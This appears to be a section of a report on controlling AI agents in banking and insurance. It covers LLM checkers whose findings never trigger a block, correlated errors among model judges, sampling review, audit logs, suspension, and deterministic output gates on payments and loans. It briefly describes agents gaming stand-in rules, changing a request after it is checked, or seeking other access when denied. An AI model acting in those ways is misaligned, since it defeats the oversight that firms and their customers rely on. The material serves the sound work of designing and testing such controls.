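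### A checker that noticed the problem but did not stop it

A checker can also fail because nobody has set its findings to trigger a block. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the automated gate flagged none.

The model-based checker had detected many of the defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected fault in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the contents of the basket or the customer's confirmation of the order. But the rubric had only three categories: the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. The checker filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice. The gate did not use any of the three categories, and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped working or broke a separate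 coded rule.

A bank could make the same mistake by buying a capable checker and sending its scores to a dashboard that isn't connected to the payment system. It could test for this by submitting a payment that should fail and confirming that the payment system stops it.

The checker also did worst on defects that depended on several messages. For example, a bank customer might ask an agent to pay a builder, correct the account number two messages later and then write "go ahead". If the agent pays the old account and replies politely, a checker that scores only the last reply may miss the error. Catching it requires the whole conversation and the payment record.

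### Why two models may make the same mistake

A second checker adds little protection if it has the same blind spots as the first. The three people who approved Citibank's payment shared blind spots, and language models can too, because they are often trained on similar text in similar ways.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in each of the same 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases.

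The effect on two checkers can be calculated from their error rate, p, and the correlation, r:

chance that both are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each checker is wrong 8% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in about 6 cases out of 1,000. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 48. That increase is close to what the researchers measured, since their models made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance.

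Choosing a checker from a different provider may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer were more likely to share errors, but also that accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones. In newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different providers were about as correlated with each other as three of Google's Gemini models were, though the experiment didn't establish why.

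Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent but did not always improve decisions. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the information in the panel's votes from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Some of the extra independence came from mistakes that only the weaker models made.

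In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences related to each other. Their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes, and the best single model matched or beat the panel. In one dataset, the panel was right only 90.9% of the time when all nine models agreed. Neither this test nor the one by Hossain and colleagues used financial cases, so the exact figures may not apply to a bank. The results are still a good reason for a bank not to treat a unanimous vote as nearly certain.

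AI systems of different types may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and using the two types in sequence improved accuracy only slightly.

A second check is more useful if it draws on different information. The FSB similarly recommends comparing AI outputs with those of alternatives that use different data or methods. In the phone wholesaler's case, many models could check the agent's claims against the inflated invoices and all accept the claims, unless the models also had market prices or shipping records.

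### How much a sample can reveal

Reviewing a sample takes less time than approving every output, but it leaves most individual errors in place. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs in a month and 50 of them (0.5%) are wrong. A random 5% sample contains 500 outputs and, on average, 2.5 errors. Even if reviewers catch all the errors in the sample, an average of 47.5 remain undiscovered. There is about an 8% chance that the sample contains no errors.

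A sample is better for estimating the error rate than for finding every error. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors, the bank can calculate the highest error rate that would still have given at least a 5% chance of this result:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates the 95% upper bound on the error rate, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 gives a bound of about 1%, which allows for as many as 100 errors among the 10,000 outputs. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the bank would need a clean sample of about 3,000.

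Both calculations assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 80%, the upper bound after a clean sample of 300 rises to about 1.25%. This matters especially for closed money-laundering alerts, where reviewers have to reinvestigate the case rather than just read the agent's explanation.

#### Sampling by risk

A bank can find more errors with the same number of reviews if it knows which outputs are likely to contain them. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs involve foreign payments or new customers, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. The bank reviews 400 of those 1,000 outputs and only 100 of the other 9,000.

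| Group | Outputs | Errors | Outputs reviewed | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 1,000 | 30 | 400 | 12 |
| Lower risk | 9,000 | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Total | 10,000 | 50 | 500 | 12.2 |

Reviewers find almost five times as many errors as they would in a simple random sample of 500. But the bank can't report 12.2 errors in 500 reviews, or 2.4%, as the agent's error rate, because risky cases are heavily overrepresented in the sample. It has to estimate the errors in each group separately and then add them.

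The bank also needs to keep reviewing some low-risk outputs, since it might have misjudged where the risks are. IBM Promontory recommends random spot checks of routine decisions, both for this reason and to keep reviewers alert. But with only 100 reviews in the low-risk group, the bank would usually find none of the group's 20 errors. It could review more of these outputs after a change to the agent, when its old estimates of risk are least reliable.

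### What a usable record contains

When a reviewer finds a wrong output, the bank has to work out what caused it and which other outputs might have the same problem. A log of only the final answer isn't enough. IBM Promontory recommends a "decision ledger", which records each step in order. The table applies this to the agent that closed the phone wholesaler's alert.

| Record | What an investigator can find out |
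|---|---|
| The task and the agent's instructions | Whether the bank asked for a price check |
| The agent's plan | Whether the agent intended to check prices |
| Each tool call, with its inputs and time | Which databases the agent searched, and for what |
| The results of each tool call | Whether the agent had the information it needed |
| Transfers of work between agents | Whether another agent lost or changed a fact |
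| The final action | What took effect, and when |

The bank should also record the versions of the model, instructions and reference data, along with any gate result or human approval. Otherwise an investigator might test the alert against later rules and reach the wrong conclusion about why it closed. The bank should keep the search terms and results too, because runs that end in the same decision can rest on different evidence, as in Khatchadourian's tests.

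The agent's written explanation should be logged, but tool calls are stronger evidence because other software records them. The agent must not be able to edit or delete these records, and Qi and colleagues recommend logs that reveal tampering. They also recommend removing personal information where possible, since a complete log of a bank agent's work could contain thousands of customers' details.

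A good log lets an investigator replay the agent's recorded steps. Running the agent again may not reproduce them.

### Suspension and reversal

Monitoring software can use the same records to raise an alert while an agent is still working. It might look for repeated attempts to open a restricted system, an unusual number of errors or a sudden rise in payments. The bank can then suspend the agent. The FSB also describes gradual options, such as moving the work from the agent to staff.

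A bank's loss from a faulty agent depends on how fast the agent acts, how long the bank takes to suspend it and how much each wrong action costs. An agent that wrongly refunds $30 ten times a minute will pay out $6,000 in 20 minutes, while one that wrongly sends $50,000 once a minute will pay out $1 million. A 20-minute response might be acceptable for the refunds but not for the transfers.

Suspension also doesn't undo mistakes already made. A late control may be enough if the bank can reverse a mistake cheaply and before anyone relies on it. For example, staff can correct a wrong category in an internal report the next morning. Citigroup reversed its mistaken $81 trillion credit within hours because the money never left the bank, but it took more than two years to settle with the last of the Revlon lenders it had paid by mistake.

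Some outputs are only partly reversible. A bank can reopen a closed money-laundering alert, but the customer may already have moved the money abroad. An insurer can withdraw a letter refusing a claim, but the customer may have borrowed money for repairs by then. The software might record both actions as reversible because an employee can change the status back. A firm should instead ask whether it can restore everyone affected to their earlier position.

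The bank can delay outputs that are hard to reverse. If it holds new payments for 30 minutes and monitoring usually detects a fault within 20, staff have time to cancel most of the wrong ones. But customers would wait longer, and a delay does little about errors that take months to discover. If the bank suspends an agent halfway through a task, staff also need a way to finish or cancel any linked steps, as they do with a blocked order.

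### Testing before deployment and after a change

Current US guidance on model risk management excludes AI agents, but banks can still apply many of its methods to them. Independent staff can examine an agent's data and design, test the agent, decide whether to approve it and monitor its results.

Testing an agent means testing the whole system. Payzun and colleagues divide this work into data, model design, performance, governance and technical implementation. They recommend defining what counts as a correct, incomplete or unsafe output before choosing how to measure performance. Testers also need to examine the agent's steps, because an agent can reach a correct answer through an unauthorised search or by misusing a tool.

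An average score can hide serious errors. If an agent gets 99% of 950 routine cases right but only 60% of 50 high-risk cases, its overall accuracy is still 97%. Payzun and colleagues recommend reporting results by category and describing the worst failures rather than relying on one score.

IBM Promontory recommends testing agents in an isolated copy of the bank's systems before they touch live data. Testers can give an agent contradictory instructions, make a tool fail or deny it access to a file, then see whether it stops, asks for help or looks for another way in. These tests can reveal problems that ordinary questions would miss, but they can't cover every situation the agent will meet.

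An agent may also change after a bank has tested it. Many agents depend on an outside vendor's model, which the vendor may update with little notice. The new version might be more accurate on average but choose tools differently or escalate fewer cases. The FSB describes banks that require vendors to notify them of changes, watch release notes for new features and schedule regular reassessments.

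Payzun and colleagues recommend treating a new model, prompt or tool as a controlled change and repeating selected tests. The bank can run the old and new versions on accepted cases, known failures and high-risk scenarios, then examine any differences. A small test may still miss a serious change. If the error rate doubles from 0.5% to 1%, 300 random cases would contain 3 errors on average instead of 1.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

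If the vendor changes the model behind a checker, the bank also has to retest the checker. Correct letters that used to score 82 might now score 76, so the old threshold of 80 would send more of them to human reviewers. Scores could also rise and let more wrong letters through. Fixed permission limits don't need this recalibration, because a $2,000 payment limit stays at $2,000 whichever model the agent uses.

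## Whether output gates should extend beyond trading

The case for extending output gates beyond trading has four premises.

1. Agents produce wrong outputs that look right.
2. Gates limit the loss from wrong outputs in trading.
3. Wrong outputs in other functions can cause comparable harm.
4. Coded rules can test for the features that make those outputs harmful.

If all four are true, firms should put gates on agents' outputs in those functions. An argument for requiring gates by law would need a further premise, that firms won't build enough of them otherwise. A bank usually bears the loss when its agent pays the wrong supplier, so it already has a reason to build a gate. A firm has less reason when the loss falls on someone else, as when an insurer refuses a customer's valid claim.

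### Mistakes that look right

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos on 30 public companies, using only official company documents. They compared 77,272 claims in the memos with the same documents. The documents contradicted only 1.2–1.8% of the claims, but 37–41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim, because a typical memo contained 50 or 60 claims. One memo on Home Depot stated in three places that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%.

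Human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they checked. The preprint leaves the results blank for its audit of claims the software marked as correct, so it's unclear how many errors the software missed.

Few of these mistakes are arithmetic errors. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 190 wrong answers from agents that analyse company filings. Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence caused 76% of them, a wrong definition or method 17%, and arithmetic and similar accounting errors 1%. One agent used the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%. The breakdown by cause is approximate because a language model categorised the errors and no person validated its choices.

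The best objection to extending gates is that people make convincing mistakes too, and agents may make fewer. That is a good reason not to single out agents, and the SEC's rule for brokers doesn't single them out. But agents also produce far more outputs. An agent with half an analyst's error rate and ten times the output makes five times as many errors. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in these tests, which would reduce the benefit of a gate but not necessarily eliminate it.

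### What gates achieve in trading

Trading gates limit how large a mistake can be, but they don't check whether a trade is a good one. Similarly, a gate on refunds would stop a $1 million refund but not a $90 refund that the bank didn't owe. The record of trading offers little evidence that gates would improve agents' decisions.

Limiting size is still valuable, because a firm can survive many small mistakes but perhaps not one very large one. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million without adequate controls on its router, while hard blocks stopped more than half of Citigroup's mistaken basket. The premise is therefore sound as a claim that gates cap losses, but it is doubtful that they prevent most errors.

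Gates can improve quality where fixed rules settle what the correct output is. An airline's policy, for example, determines whether a passenger may cancel a booking. Reddy and colleagues gave an agent five attempts at each airline task. It succeeded on all five in 8% of tasks without gates and in 26% with them. In one task, the customer gave a false time to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbade. The gate used the time in the booking database, so agents with gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16. Fixed rules may also settle whether a bank should refund a fee, but they don't settle whether it should lend to a company.

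### Harm that takes longer to appear

Mistakes outside trading can be expensive. Citibank accidentally sent Revlon's lenders about $894 million. The objection to requiring output gates elsewhere is that trading losses build up in seconds, whereas a credit committee may take a week to read a memo and an insurer can withdraw a letter. Human review may be enough where a firm has time to catch a mistake.

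Some of that time exists only because people do the work. Suppose an insurer's staff refuse 200 claims a day and misunderstand a policy clause. They would need ten working weeks to send 10,000 wrong letters, and someone would probably complain long before then, whereas an agent could send them all overnight.

Having time to correct a mistake helps only if someone notices it while it can still be fixed. A bank may never discover that it wrongly closed a money-laundering alert, and once a bad loan defaults, correcting the credit memo won't recover the money.

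Many outputs outside trading do not need a deterministic gate. An internal summary with a wrong figure usually harms nobody before a colleague corrects it, and a gate there would mostly add delay. The case for a gate holds for outputs that move money, change a customer's rights or go to an outside body, and for outputs that an agent can repeat thousands of times before anyone reads one.

### Rules that test a stand-in

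The premise about testable rules is the weakest, because a bank can follow every procedural rule and still make a bad loan. Many procedural rules are easy to write. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in regulated customer service, uses 53 coded rules to grade agents on matters such as the order of events, which tools they may use, and whether the details they submit match what the customer confirmed.

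In *Governing the Edge*, Singh and Bhowmick (2026) built a prototype in which agents process applications for commercial property and vehicle insurance. Coded rules act as hard stops, blocking an application before another agent sets a price if, for example, a driver has had two or more major violations in three years. The system enforced all of these hard stops correctly, but it decided only 70% of 20 synthetic scenarios correctly. Most of the errors came from rules that required judgement. The hard stops also relied on fields that a language model had extracted from the application, so they would fail if the model misread the number of violations.

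A firm that cannot test what it cares about may test a stand-in. A bank that wants its agent to consider a borrower's industry might require an "industry risk" section of at least 200 words. An agent or a hurried employee can satisfy that rule with 200 words of generalities. Explaining rejections makes this easier, because an agent that is told its section is too short will write a longer one.

Feedback does less harm when the rule tests a recorded fact. For example, an agent told that a property valuation is out of date still has to obtain a new one, if it cannot create the record itself.

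### Testing the consequence instead

A gate can test the consequence of an agent's reasoning, such as the amount and destination of a payment, the release of held money or the filing of a report. Other controls then deal with the reasoning itself.

| Judgement | Consequence | Rule that code can test | Control on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to lend to a company | Release of the loan | Amount, borrower and account match a valid approval | Credit committee |
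| Whether a payment is suspicious | Closure of the alert | Alerts above $100,000 go to a person | Investigator and sample review |
| Whether a policy covers a claim | Refusal letter | Refusals above $10,000 wait for a second reviewer | Claims specialist |
| What to report to a regulator | Filing | Every total matches the ledger | Finance staff |

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) develop this idea for financial agents in *Context Is Not Authority*. They point out that an agent can cause harm with information it looked up correctly. For example, it might look up a fee and quote it later in the conversation, after the firm has changed it. Their system requires separate permission for each kind of effect, so permission to set aside part of a risk budget doesn't count as permission to trade. It also checks permission again if the account, market or policy has changed.

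The system behaved as intended in all 616 test cases. The researchers wrote those cases themselves, so the result shows that the software follows its specification but doesn't show that the specification prevents losses. A crypto platform also used part of the system with real customers and reviewed it favourably, but the paper gives no figures from that review.

This reply preserves much of the argument but leads to a more modest conclusion. A limit on consequences caps the damage from a bad decision without improving the decision. Some serious consequences also involve small sums. Refusing a $400 claim might leave a family without heating, and no sensible dollar threshold would catch it.

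### How to build such a gate

The first step is to have the agent enter each amount, date, customer and source in a form, from which software copies the figures into the text. *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026) describes a system that prepares corporate banking presentations this way. The system keeps a register of figures with their units, periods and formulas. In an invented example, the register gives a company's net debt as 2.99 times its annual earnings. If the model writes "about 3.0x" itself, the software rejects the text. It also rejects a heading that claims the ratio has fallen when the register shows a rise from 2.53.

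Five language models scored the system's presentations 20 to 34 points higher, out of 95, than those the same model wrote from a short prompt. The scores reflect the templates and calculations as well as the checks, so they don't show how many errors the checks caught.

Software then recomputes the figures from source records. Confirming that a number appears somewhere in a company's accounts isn't enough. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "right number, wrong account" for a figure that matches a filing but belongs to another company, period or concept, such as last year's revenue reported as this year's in a memo.

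Guan and colleagues tested a system on 357 answers from financial agents. It checks the period, unit, source and formula of each figure, and can accept an answer, reject it or abstain if it lacks evidence.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 wrong answers | 21 | 135 | 34 |
| 167 correct answers | 69 | 65 | 33 |

The system stopped most wrong answers, but it also rejected almost as many correct answers as it accepted. It did far better on simple totals from financial statements, where it rejected 94 of 96 wrong answers and only 17 of about 500 correct ones. In both tests, a language model organised the inputs before the coded checks ran, so a bank that wants a true output gate would have to take the period and unit directly from its own records.

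The firm also has to write its policy as code. A person can do this rule by rule, or a language model can produce a first draft. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe a system they built at the company Corners. It converts a written policy into rules, repairs or discards the defective ones, and enforces the resulting rules without a model. They tested it on simulated customer service.

| | Airline | Retail |
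|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke policy, without the gate | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 188 of 611 (30.8%) |
| Changes that broke policy, with the gate | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Draft rules with structural defects | 37% | 13% |

With the gate, the number of airline changes that followed the policy fell only slightly, from 119 to 113, which suggests that the gate mostly prevented violations rather than useful work. The share of changes that broke policy without the gate depends on how strictly one reads the rule that customers must confirm a change. On a looser reading, it was 36.8% for the airline agent.

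The defective rules show what could go wrong if a bank converted its policy manual into rules automatically. One draft rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before taking any action, so it blocked the searches needed for authentication and no conversation could continue. Another rule, from the development stage, refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had completed its task. Yu and colleagues found the second rule by replaying the rules on past conversations, and a bank could test its own rules the same way on last year's approved loans.

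*Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes a more ambitious version that translates financial regulations into a formal language and requires a mathematical proof that each action complies. The paper claims "cryptographic-level compliance certainty". The proof shows only that an action satisfies the translated rule. If the translation leaves out an exception in the law, the software could approve an illegal action with a valid proof.

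The last step is to enforce the rules where the action takes place, which for a payment is the payment system rather than the agent's own software. The payment system then applies the same check to every request, whether it comes from the agent, a sub-agent or an employee. It must also check the exact version of the request it will execute, or the agent could change the account number after the check.

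In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that the rules should consider an agent's earlier steps as well as its next one. A lender could then block an agent from releasing a loan if the same agent had changed the borrower's bank details that morning.

When a gate correctly blocks an action, the task is still unfinished. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. This is another reason to send repeated rejections to a person.

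### An agent that drafts a credit memorandum

A credit memorandum assesses a proposed loan to a company and recommends whether to make it. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists drafting these memos among the uses of generative AI in commercial lending. In an invented example, an agent recommends lending $2 million to a food distributor, which would bring the company's total debt to $5.1 million. Bank policy limits debt to 3.5 times annual earnings.

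The agent reports earnings of $1.7 million, which puts debt at 3.0 times earnings, but the earnings figure comes from the previous year's accounts. Earnings in the latest year were $1.4 million, which puts debt at 3.6 times earnings. A gate that relied on the agent's figure would pass the loan, just as the debt-to-income check failed to catch the misread payslip. The gate would block the loan if it recomputed the ratio from the latest accounts.

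The bank builds the gate in the four steps above. Its loan system releases money only after the memo has passed the gate and an authorised person has approved that exact version. The table shows how the gate would treat nine possible problems.

| Problem in the memo or the loan | What the gate does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings come from the wrong year | Compares the figure and year with the latest accounts | Caught |
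| Debt exceeds 3.5 times earnings | Recalculates the ratio | Caught |
| The text gives the loan as $2.5 million and the summary as $2 million | Fills in both from one field | Prevented |
| The valuation of the company's warehouse is three years old | Compares its date with a 12-month limit | Caught |
| The loan would go to an account in another company's name | Compares the account with the borrower's record | Caught |
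| The forecast assumes that lost customers will return | Nothing | Passes |
| The memo omits that one supermarket buys 60% of the company's goods | Nothing, unless policy requires sales by customer | Passes |
| The borrower falsified its accounts | Compares the memo with the false accounts | Passes |
| The agent compared the company only with weaker rivals | Nothing | Passes |

The gate catches mistakes that would embarrass the bank and some that would cost it money. An experienced lender would probably worry more about the last four.

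The bank can add rules as it learns. After a loss, it might require every memo to list the borrower's five largest customers, and escalate any loan where one customer accounts for more than 40% of sales. A gate could then detect a memo that omits the list, but these rules won't help if the next borrower's problem is a lawsuit.

Research on memo review has mostly avoided these harder problems. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) asked language models to find defects in 300 synthetic credit memos. All the defects were inconsistencies that a program could verify, and the test excluded omissions and matters of judgement. One memo gave monthly income as 37,000 Taiwanese dollars but later used 31,700 to test affordability, with the explanation that overtime had been left out. A program can easily catch this by comparing the two numbers and ignoring the explanation. Dividing the review among three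 agents caught more defects with most models but also produced more false alarms.

A language model may still be useful for policy rules that require reading. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model checked 11 loan applications against 36 rules. It found 11 of the 13 known exceptions to policy and some that nobody had marked, such as missing collateral, but it also wrongly flagged some rules. Because of these errors, a memo the model flags should go to a person rather than be blocked.

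The gate could also mislead whoever approves the loan, because a screen showing "24 of 24 checks passed" may make a weak memo look sound. The bank could reduce that risk by listing what the gate did not test, starting with the forecast.

### What a gate costs and saves

Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong, and each wrong output costs the bank $5,000. A gate falsely blocks 2% of the correct outputs, and each false block costs $50 in staff time and delay. These figures are illustrative. The table compares a gate that catches 60% of the errors with one that catches only 5% because most of the errors are errors of judgement.

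| | No gate | Catches 60% | Catches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that take effect | 100 | 40 | 95 |
| Loss from wrong outputs | $500,000 | $200,000 | $475,000 |
| False blocks | 0 | 198 | 198 |
| Cost of false blocks | $0 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Total | $500,000 | $209,900 | $484,900 |

The better gate saves $290,100 and the weaker one $15,100, before the cost of building and maintaining them. If that cost came to $50,000, the weaker gate would lose money.

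False blocks can matter much more than this. If a gate rejected right and wrong outputs at the same rates as Guan and colleagues' system did on agents' answers, it would stop 71 of the 100 errors but also block about 3,850 correct outputs. At $50 per false block, the total cost would be about $337,000, assuming outputs took effect when the system abstained. The gate would still pay for itself, but not if each false block cost more than about $92. Their test used difficult questions, and more than half of the answers were wrong, so a bank should measure these rates on its own work.

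If agents made fewer errors, a poor gate would stop being worth using before a good one did. With only 0.1% of outputs wrong, the loss without a gate would be $50,000. The gate that catches 60% of errors would reduce the total to about $30,000, while the one that catches 5% would raise it to about $57,500 because its false blocks would cost more than the errors it stopped.

An average loss of $5,000 can also come mostly from one very large error. Suppose 99 of the 100 errors cost about $1,000 each and the other costs $400,000. A simple limit on the amount might catch only the large one, but it would prevent about 80% of the loss by catching 1% of the errors. Trading gates work best in this situation, and payments and loan releases resemble it more than customer advice does. A bank should therefore judge a gate by the money it saves as well as the share of errors it catches.

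### The case for proportionate supervision

Many regulators and firms, including the FSB, prefer principles that let each firm choose controls to suit its risks. Agents change quickly, firms differ widely, and the cost of complying with a detailed rule falls hardest on small firms.

A mandate could also make controls worse. If banks met it by checking only that every field in a closed money-laundering alert is filled in, they might spend less on experienced investigators, who are more likely to notice an inflated invoice. Fixed rules also disadvantage honest customers with unusual circumstances, such as a self-employed borrower whose income records don't fit the form.

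A mandate for output gates outside trading would be less urgent if agents rarely acted alone, as Gong expects in the near term. Zhu and Cai argue that controls on trading agents should match the agents' authority. If the same principle applies elsewhere in finance, a bank should add a gate when it lets an agent release money, but has much less need of one while the agent only drafts a memo.

A firm can claim to follow a principle with very little evidence that it does. "Appropriate human oversight" could describe an investigator who spends 20 minutes on each alert or one who spends a minute, and a supervisor may not find out which until after a loss. A gate, however, leaves a record of every output it stopped, and an examiner can test it in an afternoon by submitting a payment that it should block.

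The two approaches differ less than they appear to. A regulator could require gates for a short list of actions that are hard to reverse, such as large payments, releases of held funds and loan disbursements. Firms would set the limits themselves, as they do under the SEC's market access rule, and could control the agents' reasoning however they liked. Supervisors would still have to check that the limits were low enough to block some transactions.

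A regulator could also gather evidence before requiring gates. It could ask a group of banks to run gates in the background for six months, recording what each gate would have blocked but letting it through. Staff would then investigate those cases and a random sample of the rest. The results would provide measured values for the error rate, the catch rate and the false blocks in the calculation above, separately for payments, loans and alerts.
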